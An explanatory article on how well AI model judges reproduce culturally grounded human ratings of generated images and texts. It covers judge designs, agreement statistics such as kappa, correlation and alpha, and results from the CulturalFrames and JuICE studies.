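# Do AI judges reproduce human judgments that depend on culture?

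## What is a model judge, and when does a judgment depend on culture?

A model judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or finds errors in images and texts in place of a human rater. Developers mostly use model judges on the output of other AI models, including text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a picture can go wrong. The prompt is "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", and the picture shows the couple but no sacred fire or officiating priest. The picture includes everything the prompt names, but to someone who knows Hindu weddings, the ceremony is missing.

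A human rater with that knowledge would probably mark the picture down. Whether a model judge would do the same depends partly on how it produces its score.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A model judge takes an item and an instruction and returns a verdict. In *VIEScore*, Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) wrote this as a function, f(I, O, C*) = (rationale, score), where I is the rating instruction, O is the image, and C* is the set of conditions the image had to meet, such as the prompt or a required style. The function f is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It writes its reasons before it gives the score.

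Ku and colleagues have the model rate each image twice, once with the conditions, for how well the image fits them, and once without, so that they cannot interfere, for how natural and undistorted the image looks. Each pass yields one or more sub-scores from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the square root of the lowest fit score times the lowest quality score. If the wedding picture got 9 for fit, and 8 and 7 for quality, its overall score would be √(9 × 7), or about 7.9. Because only the lowest sub-scores count, failing a single criterion lowers the overall score. But the missing fire can lower it only if the instruction mentions the fire or the model takes it into account unprompted.

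A model judge can score answers, compare them or list their errors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) had vision-language models score single answers from 1 to 5, choose the better of two answers (or declare a tie), and rank a batch of answers from best to worst. A list of errors is more informative for long texts. Researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada used that format in *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers. The judge receives a user's request and the full answer, goes through the answer paragraph by paragraph, and returns the passages it considers wrong.

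### Four kinds of judge

Prompted vision-language models are one of four kinds of judge that researchers use for images. The oldest kind is the embedding metric, which measures how close an image and a text lie in a model's internal representation. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for grading machine-written captions of photographs, and other researchers later applied it to generated images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to place matching pictures and captions near each other. CLIP turns the image into a list of 512 numbers, v, and the text into another, c. The score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to roughly 0 to 1, because the cosines in practice run only from about 0 to 0.4. The method is fast, scoring roughly 4,000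 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, but it produces no explanation, and a user who cares about the fire can specify that only by adding the fire to the text.

Question-answering metrics break the prompt into parts. In the version that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, proposed, a language model (GPT-3 at the time) writes questions and expected answers from the prompt, and a second model filters out the unreliable ones. A third model then answers the remaining questions by looking at the image. The score is the share of answers that match:

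faithfulness = (number of matching answers) / (number of questions)

For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions include whether the dog is wet or dry and whether it is next to the ocean or in it. Every expected answer has to follow from the prompt, so the wedding prompt would produce questions about the bride, the groom and the vows, but none about the fire. Leaving out the fire could not lower the image's score, even if all three models could answer every question about Hindu ritual correctly. A vision-language judge prompted to rate how well the image fits the prompt can take the fire into account without a question about it.

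The fourth kind, the reward model, learns to score images from human preferences. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained what they describe as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation, using 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. Such training commonly uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each image a score s and takes the probability that a person prefers image A to image B to be 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If the people who made those choices seldom noticed a missing fire, training is unlikely to teach the reward model to give an image a lower score for it.

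Newer models have replaced the ones in these designs, but the ideas are still used in combination. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent system from Arena Intelligence and the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained a reward model on about 5 million of the user votes that Arena's public leaderboard uses to rank models, and added a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to each item. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered them for each generated image.

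A further 26,000 questions check for unwanted content, and some of these cover requirements that the prompt only implies. If a prompt asks for a minimalist image, for example, unrequested objects count against the picture. The model that writes the questions can therefore cover some of what a prompt leaves unsaid, but this creates a new risk. If the model lacks information about the Hindu ceremony, it might treat a fire as unwanted content. Ban and colleagues limit this risk by applying these questions only to prompts that call for literal adherence.

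In that system the judge's scores are a training signal, and the text-to-image model learns to produce whatever scores well. Developers also use judges to compare models on benchmarks, choose which model to deploy and filter out content below a quality threshold. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) attribute the demand for judges to the speed of the industry, which needs measurements it can repeat automatically across models and datasets. Ku and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2023, when the standard they compared against required three people to rate every image. They also complained that human preferences are subjective. But when a judgment depends on culture, a particular group's preferences may be exactly what the judge is supposed to reproduce.

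### From winks to weddings

A culturally grounded judgment is an assessment that relies on knowledge, norms or associations shared within a community. Deciding whether a picture shows a proper wedding relies on these, while counting the people in it does not. The same detail in a picture can also call for opposite judgments in different places. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) mentions the circle of thumb and forefinger, which means "OK" in the United States and is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil.

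Nayak and colleagues divide what people expect of an image into explicit and implicit expectations. The prompt states the explicit ones, such as the bride and groom. Implicit expectations, such as the fire and the priest, are not in the prompt, but people from the culture infer them from shared common sense, and the image must meet them to look authentic.

The idea that a full description has to include such unstated meaning is older than AI evaluation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink, perhaps after practicing in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description, whereas a thick description includes what the boy is doing, such as signaling, mocking or rehearsing.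 In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) treated thick description as the main task of anthropology. He described culture as "webs of significance" that people have spun themselves, and he thought studying it meant interpreting those webs, much as a literary critic interprets a text.

Geertz was arguing against Ward Goodenough, who defined a society's culture as whatever a person has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. Goodenough's definition would suit someone building a model judge, since it suggests that they could write the culture down as rules and check the judge against them. Geertz thought this approach led to endless disputes over whether the rules captured what people really think or merely simulated it cleverly. The same dispute can arise over a model judge, because it might agree with local raters on every picture and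 still reach its verdicts in a different way.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, brought the distinction to generated images. They held workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented on the resulting pictures alone and then discussed them in groups. From these discussions the researchers drew five dimensions of judgment:

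- **Incorrectness** concerns things with a fixed physical form, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower, which a picture either gets right or does not.
- **Missingness** is the absence of what people expect to see. One participant noted that the pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach.
- **Specificity** asks whether a detail belongs to this group or to a neighboring one, as with the regional styles of sari.
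- **Coherence** asks whether the elements belong together. A participant from India objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship.
- **Connotation** is what a picture suggests beyond what it shows. Pakistani participants saw a Western stereotype in a set of images where every man had a beard.

Qadri and colleagues accept thin evaluation for landmarks but object to developers applying it to everything. Their own material shows why the alternative is hard to automate. When asked why a picture felt wrong, some participants could say only that "there's a vibe", and a judge that works from written criteria cannot use an objection that nobody has put into words.

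*JuICE* adapts these dimensions into types of error in text. Thin errors are checkable mistakes of fact or grammar. Thick errors, which include failures of tone, are mistakes of connotation, fit, specificity or omission that need local interpretation to identify.

| Category | Kind | Example from *JuICE* |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | *Kacang kedelai* (soybean) in place of *susu kedelai* (soy milk) in Indonesian |
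| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A bachelor's degree in environmental science at a university that does not offer one |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | "Nailed It!" as encouragement for Korean students, who would expect a Korean phrase |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Making traditional snacks in a school garden where every other activity is farming |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as a synonym for Islamic recitation |
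| Cultural connotation error | Thick | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in a Javanese setting, where it suggests spirits and death |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | A list of Indonesia's minority religions that omits Catholicism and Confucianism |

The line between thin and thick is not always clear. The omission in the last row counts as thick, but anyone with a list of Indonesia's six officially recognized religions could spot it. A story that sends a Bangladeshi character to a coffee shop is a better example of what "thick" means. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so checking a reference work would not reveal an error, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

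### Knowledge, sight and preference

A judge may pass the wedding picture because it lacks the information that the ceremony involves a fire. Yadav and colleagues object that tests of cultural knowledge often cover only what an object is called, when they could also cover who prepares a dish, whether people make it at home or buy it from a stall, and whether it has religious significance. A model could name every object in the wedding picture but be unable to identify what any of them is for.

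The judge may also have learned about the fire but fail to detect whether the picture contains one. Learning more about weddings would not fix that failure. For example, the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 49 patches, which preserves little detail in the border of a sari or the shape of a small ritual object.

A judge may also lack a community's preferences about how others should depict it. Johnson and colleagues base their notion of cultural appropriateness on such preferences. Roughly, they define it as the degree to which an image respects a community's values, norms and knowledge, and they let the community decide what that requires. Facts do not settle such questions. In the Pakistani workshop that Qadri and colleagues held, participants all knew that their cities have electricity poles, but they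 debated whether pictures should include them. One remarked that ambassadors would want the poles gone, "but we want to have stray cats" and poles. Qadri and colleagues distinguish such disagreements from gaps in knowledge, which discussion can fill. A judge's score for such a picture favors one side, whether or not its developers intended that.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Researchers who compare a judge with "people from the culture" have to decide who those people are, and they usually choose the inhabitants of a country. Nayak and colleagues explicitly assume that people within a country share a substantial amount of cultural knowledge, implicit understandings and norms. This assumption is plausible for many everyday matters, and it makes recruiting raters practical.

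It fails in fairly ordinary cases, though. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described the egg-breaking contests held for the holiday of Nauroz in Skardu, in the north, while another had never heard of anyone celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. A participant from Kashmir pointed out that adding women in hijabs might make a picture of India more diverse, but in Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, it shows the dominant group. A picture can also seem out of date, as when one Pakistani participant thought that a picture of the country looked like the 1970s.

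For this reason, Johnson and colleagues did not group people by country alone. They ran separate workshops for the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, because an object such as the *Chundan Vallam*, the snake boat of Kerala's water festivals, would not be widely known in Tamil Nadu. Their other group was blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, whose shared objects include the guide cane and the braille notetaker. That culture is based on disability, and a sample of typical British raters would mostly miss it.

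Even where it is reasonable to group people by country, the raters are only some of that country's people. *JuICE* drew its annotators largely from university communities, so they may notice the errors that younger and more educated speakers notice. Nayak and colleagues chose raters who were born in the country, hold its nationality, spent most of their childhood there and, except in the case of China, still live there. They did not select raters by religion, so an Indian Christian could rate the picture of the Hindu wedding but a Hindu from Sri Lanka could not.

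## How is a judge's agreement with people measured?

Researchers measure agreement by giving an AI judge items that people have already assessed and comparing the two sets of judgments. The method of comparison depends on whether the judge answers yes or no, gives scores or lists errors.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose local raters find only 10 of 100 generated images acceptable. A judge that rejects every image agrees with them 90% of the time without distinguishing acceptable images from unacceptable ones.

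Cohen's kappa adjusts for this base-rate trap by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_c is the agreement expected if the raters and the judge each gave their answers at random, keeping their own shares of yes and no. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The raters say no to 90% of the images and the judge to 100%, so p_c = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is zero. A second judge that accepts 8 of the 10 good images and 8 of the bad ones also agrees with the raters on 90% of the images, but its kappa is much higher.

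| | Judge that always says no | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good images accepted (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Bad images rejected (of 90) | 90 | 82 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 77.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Real data can be just as lopsided. When Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-4o on images of the mridangam, a South Indian drum, it agreed with a human annotator 84% of the time, but a judge that rejected every image would have agreed 90% of the time.

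Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is, so it is risky to compare kappas from datasets with different base rates. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed almost all the dogs. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Calculating agreement separately for each answer helps to interpret kappa. In the original data, this agreement was 94% for passes and 22% for failures.

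Kowalska and colleagues also consider the usual cut-offs for a "good" kappa somewhat arbitrary. Comparing a judge's kappa with the kappa between two people on the same task is more informative. For example, *JuICE* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort cultural and linguistic errors into types. On a sample of 191 errors, kappa was 0.56 between the model and a human, and 0.59 between two humans.

### Scores on a scale

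For scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with people's scores, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the items' ranks, so only their order matters. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks four pictures as people do but swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ties complicate matters. As Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out, if raters score 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 of the items must share a score, and statisticians disagree about how well rank correlations handle so many ties.

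Neither correlation shows whether the scores are too high. Suppose people give four pictures 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Both correlations are a perfect 1. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, reveals the problem:

MAE = (2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 1.25 points

This matters when someone acts on the scores. A developer who discards every picture that scores below 3 would keep all four using this judge's scores, but only two using people's scores. A judge can also score consistently too low. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points below people. Its correlation with their scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

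The judge in the picture example shows score compression: it uses only part of the scale. Chen and colleagues found this in 2024 in Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which tended to give scores of around 4 and seldom gave 1 or 2. Newer models still do this to some extent. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on images of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of the ratings were 1 or 2.

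Lee and colleagues report both correlation and mean absolute error, which is sensible because mean absolute error can also mislead. If people rate nearly every picture 3 or 4, a judge that always answers 3.5 will be off by only half a point on those pictures, but its scores won't distinguish the better pictures from the worse ones.

### Marked passages

When a judge lists errors in a text, percentage agreement and kappa are hard to apply, because there is no natural way to count the passages that it correctly left unmarked. Researchers use precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the judge's marked passages that are errors according to the human reference, and recall is the share of the reference errors that the judge marked. F1 combines the two:

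F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On *JuICE*, in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55, for an F1 of 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.55, but it found only 36% of the errors, so its F1 was lower, at 0.44. Someone who has to check every marked passage by hand may prefer Claude, but someone who wants to catch as many errors as possible would choose Gemini.

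These figures also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an error. For *JuICE*, two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked each answer independently. A passage marked by one speaker stayed in the reference only if the other speaker confirmed it, and a passage marked by a model needed confirmation from both speakers. This keeps out careless markings, but it also removes errors that only one speaker recognized, which lowers the precision of a judge that finds them. Recall can be inflated because models proposed some of the reference errors. On the errors people had found, no model's recall was above 0.48.

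### How much do people agree with each other?

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within a group of raters. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between raters about the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the items. Alpha works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale it can count a 1 against a 4 as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. By convention, 0.80 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

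Agreement on cultural judgments often falls well short of that. Nayak and colleagues recruited three raters per image, who reached an alpha of 0.32 for how well an image fits its prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. An alpha of 0.32 means the raters disagreed 68% as much as they would have by chance. Nayak and colleagues report that earlier studies of cultural images had similar or lower agreement. A low alpha can come from careless raters, vague instructions or real differences of opinion, such as the one over electricity poles in Pakistani street scenes, and alpha does not distinguish between these causes.

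Elangovan and colleagues object to treating a model as one more rater in such a calculation. Alpha assumes that raters are interchangeable and, like kappa, is designed for random mistakes, but a model's mistakes tend to be systematic. A judge that overlooks the sacred fire in one picture of a Hindu wedding will probably overlook it in the next, and averaging over repeated runs would not remove the mistake.

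### The limit set by human disagreement

If raters disagree, no judge can match them all. One way to see how high a judge could score is to treat each rating as the sum of a view that the raters share and the rater's own error. If these errors are equally large for all raters and independent of each other and of the shared view, the correlation between two raters, r, is the share of the variation in their ratings that comes from the shared view.

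If two raters' scores correlate at r, a judge that matched the raters' shared view perfectly would correlate with one rater at √r. This is higher than r because only one of the two sets of scores contains errors. If r = 0.4, the judge's correlation with one rater would be about 0.63.

Averaging several raters cancels out some of their errors. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, meaning the correlation expected between that average and the average of another k raters:

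R_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4 and k = 3, this is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. The perfect judge would correlate with the three-rater average at √0.67, or about 0.82. A fourth human rater would correlate with that average at √(0.4 × 0.67), or about 0.52.

| Compared with | Another human rater | A perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| The average of three raters | 0.52 | 0.82 |

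The correlation between humans is therefore a point of comparison rather than a limit on how well a judge can do. In this example, a judge that correlates at 0.6 with the three-rater average does better than a typical person and could still improve considerably. Researchers do not always make this distinction. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses the correlation between single raters and the group's average as an estimated "upper bound", but warns that models may exceed it.

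Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, reports a real case with numbers close to these. About 80 trained raters scored 140 speeches, nearly all by learners of English. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62, almost exactly the square root of 0.39. An automated scorer that combined speech timing with a fluency score from the language model DeepSeek-chat correlated with the consensus at 0.82, which was better than 81% of the individual raters. A perfect scorer could have reached 0.99, because with so many raters the consensus was nearly free of error.

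Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the square-root rule without assuming that every item is equally hard to rate, and checks it by splitting raters into two halves. For a set of film ratings, the predicted and actual correlations between the halves were both 0.73. For one set of speech recordings, they were 0.26 and 0.30.

The assumption that raters' errors are independent can fail. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) discusses SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries whose three expert raters saw each other's scores before a second round. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The experts may have corrected mistakes, but they may also have copied each other's, in which case the formula would overstate their reliability. Raters can also share errors without meeting. If they all attended the same university and missed the same religious detail, the calculation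 would count the omission as part of their shared view.

A judge may agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still miss things that are obvious to them. Elangovan and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with five human raters on whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, the alpha among people was 0.70, and between the human majority and the model's usual answer it was 0.72. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83. The human alpha on these items was 1 by construction, so comparing the two is not entirely fair, but a judge that reproduced the majority view would also have scored 1. The model's overall alpha looked good partly because of the noisiest items, where the alpha among people was 0.04 and even a random answer would often have matched someone's.

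A judge's agreement also depends on the reference pool, the group of human raters it is compared with. SummEval has a second pool of five crowdworkers, who rated the same summaries. Narayanan found that Qwen2.5-32B's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average rating for coherence had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts, so they were not answering at random. They were apparently judging something different from the experts, whose average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. Reliability therefore does not show that a pool has rated the right thing. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues report separate figures for American and Chinese raters.

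### The right score for the wrong reason

A local rater might give the wedding picture a 2 because the fire is missing, while an AI judge gives it a 2 because the bride's hands are distorted. If the text-to-image models that leave out ritual objects also tend to draw bad hands, the judge's scores will correlate with local raters' scores across a benchmark. That correlation could disappear when a newer model draws the hands properly but still leaves out the fire.

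Data from Nayak and colleagues suggest that a judge could partly agree with people without considering culture. Their raters' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their scores for how well the image fit the prompt, and of 0.45 with their scores for image quality. A judge that copied the quality scores exactly would therefore correlate with the overall scores at about 0.45. A judge's explanations may not show whether it considered culture, because Nayak and colleagues found that the explanations from judges such as VIEScore did not align with those people gave.

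### Define, build, apply

To decide what a score measures, researchers have to look at how they produced it. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published a framework for measuring abstract concepts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI in *Position*. The framework has three main steps, and a cultural error can enter at each.

Researchers begin with a broad concept and narrow it to an explicit definition, which specifies what they will observe and how they will combine the observations into a score. For example, Wallach and colleagues describe how researchers might define text that demeans social groups by listing patterns such as comparing a group to animals. People with disabilities could object that this leaves out calling them "inspirational". In the wedding example, a definition that covers only what the prompt names leaves out the fire,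 whichever judge researchers then choose.

The measuring instrument includes the instructions, the rating scale, the rule for combining scores, and the people or model that will apply them. If the definition mentions a ritual fire but the model cannot tell one from a row of candles, the error comes from the instrument. The choice of human raters also matters. Wallach and colleagues discuss two stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, that did not define stereotypes explicitly enough. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, which could conflict over whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

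Researchers then apply the instrument to the items they choose. An instrument that works for Hindu weddings would wrongly penalize pictures of Christian weddings in India for having no sacred fire. Wallach and colleagues therefore want researchers to check an instrument's validity again whenever they use it in a new context.

Johnson and colleagues used this framework to define cultural appropriateness with the communities concerned. Wallach and colleagues argue that members of such communities can contribute more easily when the definition is separate from the technical instrument, because they can dispute what the definition should cover without understanding the code.

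They see checking a judge against human labels as only one narrow test of validity. They also recommend testing discriminant validity, which means checking that the scores differ from measurements of something else. For example, if a judge's scores for cultural fit were nearly identical to its scores for image quality, it would probably not be measuring cultural fit.

Agreement statistics compare only the final verdicts, so low agreement does not show which step went wrong. Agreement can also be high despite a faulty definition if the judge and the human raters both follow it.

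## How closely do judges match local people's ratings of images?

In the 2025 study that supplied the Hindu wedding example, Nayak and colleagues also collected local people's ratings of 3,637 generated images and compared them with scores from seven automatic judges. The best judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with people's ratings. How bad that is depends on how well local people agree with each other and on a detail of the calculation that they do not report.

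### Ten countries and 983 prompts

The CulturalFrames dataset covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Its prompts come from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that explains the customs of Australia's migrant communities to the public. GPT-4o turned passages about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and significant dates into short prompts such as "Iranian family praying together at home". GPT-4o and Gemini then discarded prompts that were too abstract, culturally wrong or impossible to depict. Finally, three people from the relevant country judged whether they could observe each scene there and whether it fit their values. A majority accepted 983 prompts.

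Guides for outsiders tend to cover well-known customs, so a judge may need only guidebook knowledge to work out what a prompt is about. But the raters could object to anything in the picture, including details that no guide mentions.

Four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux.1-dev, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image) each made one picture per prompt. Safety filters blocked 290 of Imagen 3's pictures, mostly because of policies against depicting children, and 5 of GPT-Image's, leaving 3,637 pictures across the four models. To check whether one picture per prompt was enough, Nayak and colleagues examined four pictures for each of 20 prompts whose pictures raters had criticized. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures had the same problem. For example, one Polish prompt described children floating a Marzanna doll down a river to end the winter, and none of its four pictures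 contained the doll.

About 390 people took part through the recruitment platform Prolific, at least 25 from each country. Three of them rated each image, for a total of 10,911 ratings. They first scored how well the image fit the prompt, as 0, 0.5 or 1, considering both explicit and implicit expectations. Anyone who gave less than 1 had to mark which kind of expectation the image did not meet and explain what was wrong. The raters also flagged stereotypes, scored image quality on the same three-point scale, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

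Raters gave fit scores below 1 in 44% of cases. In half of these cases they objected only to explicit elements, which the prompt mentioned, in 31% only to implicit ones, which it did not, and in 18% to both. Almost half of the complaints therefore involved something missing from the prompt. About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit elements, compared with about one-third of those from Japan and Iran. A judge that checks an image only against what the prompt mentions would therefore miss more of the objections from Japanese and Iranian raters.

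### How the judges scored

The two best judges of fit were UnifiedReward, a reward model built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and VIEScore, which used GPT-4o. Their rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.31 and 0.30, respectively. The correlation between human raters was 0.38. Although UnifiedReward was not trained specifically for cultural images, it did much better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

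For the overall score, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.31 for VIEScore and 0.28 for UnifiedReward, compared with 0.42 between people. All the judges did worse on image quality. VIEScore was again the best, followed by UnifiedReward at 0.17. DeQA, a model trained to assess image quality, had a correlation of about zero.

The judges did worst on image quality, the question that sounds least cultural, but culture affects those ratings too. Nayak and colleagues found that people usually called an image unnatural because the scene or something in it seemed implausible for the setting. A judge that looks only for blur and extra fingers would miss this.

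### Is a correlation of 0.3 poor?

Nayak and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics "correlate poorly" with human judgments. They do not specify, in the paper or its appendix, whether they compared each judge with single ratings or with the average of an image's three ratings. The difference matters, because averages are easier to match. The formulas for the limit set by human disagreement give these figures for a human correlation of 0.38:

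| Compared with | Best judge (UnifiedReward) | Another local rater | A perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| The average of three ratings | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Only one of the two rows for UnifiedReward can be right. If the first is right, UnifiedReward matched local people's ratings nearly as well as another local person did, but if the second is right, it did clearly worse.

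Dividing UnifiedReward's score by the perfect judge's score gives an estimate of its correlation with the raters' shared view, which is 0.31 / 0.62 = 0.50 in the first case and 0.31 / 0.80 = 0.39 in the second. A single local rater's correlation with that view is 0.62. Squaring these correlations, the judge accounts for 25% or 15% of the variation in the shared view, and a single rater accounts for 38%.

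Even the best judge captured little of the local view, so "poor" is a fair description, but it doesn't mean that any local person would do far better. Replacing one rater with UnifiedReward might reduce accuracy only slightly, but replacing a panel of three would reduce it a lot, because the panel's average correlates with the shared view at 0.80.

Raters sometimes disagreed about how much an error mattered. Two Chinese raters noticed that the porridge in a picture of the Laba Festival was not Laba porridge, which contains at least eight ingredients. One gave the picture 0 for fit and the other gave it 0.5, so a judge that spotted the wrong porridge could still match only one of them. Raters aged 45 and over were also stricter, giving images an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.75 from those aged 18 to 24, so the ages of an image's three raters could affect its score.

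Part of the judges' success may have nothing to do with culture. People gave GPT-Image's pictures an average of 0.85 for fit and Flux's 0.63. If the correlations pool all four text-to-image models, part of a judge's 0.3 correlation could come from recognizing which pictures the better model made.

Nayak and colleagues themselves used VIEScore in a later experiment. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash add cultural detail to 200 prompts, and Flux's average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. Averaging over many images reduces VIEScore's random errors but not its systematic ones, so without new human ratings it is hard to tell how much better the pictures looked to local people.

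### Do the judge's reasons match people's complaints?

VIEScore explains its scores, so Nayak and colleagues could check whether its explanations identified the same problems as the raters. They used images in which at least two raters had reported and explained a mistake. Four language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat) scored how much of the raters' complaints VIEScore's explanation covered. A score of 1 meant the explanation was irrelevant or contradicted the raters, 2 meant it covered a small part of their complaints, 3 about half, and 5 all of them. The average was 2.19. Rewriting VIEScore's instructions to resemble those for human raters only slightly improved this average and the correlation for fit.

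VIEScore's explanations sometimes praised what the rater had criticized. One picture was supposed to show a Japanese family eating *osechi-ryori*, the traditional New Year dishes. A rater objected that the food looked more like sushi and that the family held their chopsticks strangely, but the explanation described the osechi-ryori as prominently featured. In a picture meant to show the Aparecida shrine in Brazil, the rater saw a generic Catholic church, but the explanation described the scene as closely matching the shrine.

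Four model judges gave the scores behind the average of 2.19. Nayak and colleagues reviewed 100 of the scores, sampled across countries, and found them consistent and of high quality, but they don't report how often they agreed with the models. One of the judges, GPT-4o, had also written the explanations, although averaging its scores with those of the other three limits any bias toward its own work.

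The test also lacks a human comparison, and a local person might not score 5 either. The explanation had to cover every rater's complaints, and raters often noticed different things. For a picture of Sikh children in a classroom, one rater said that the children looked foreign, and another said that Sikh girls do not wear turbans. Either comment, if scored in place of VIEScore's explanation, would have missed the other complaint. The low average is still informative, because a judge that contradicts the raters has done worse than one that notices only half of the problems.

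### Why CLIPScore and TIFA do worse

TIFA, the question-answering metric, correlated less with local people's ratings than UnifiedReward or VIEScore did. Nayak and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions cover only what the prompt states. That would explain why it misses the 31% of complaints that concern only implicit elements. But half of the complaints concerned only explicit elements, which TIFA should be able to check, so errors by the models that write and answer the questions may also lower its correlation.

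One prompt was for pictures of families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, and raters complained that the pictures showed *baozi* (filled buns) instead. Asking a model whether a picture shows dumplings helps only if the model can tell dumplings from baozi.

CLIPScore was consistently weak at matching local people's ratings. *CuRe* (2025) points out that embedding metrics depend on the underlying model's training data. For example, a model can recognize a dish as typical of Ecuador only if its training data links the two often enough. CLIPScore can go wrong even on common words. In a test described in *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025), it scored a picture with actual elephants higher than a more accurate picture of the "elephant ant man" game, an Indonesian variant of rock-paper-scissors.

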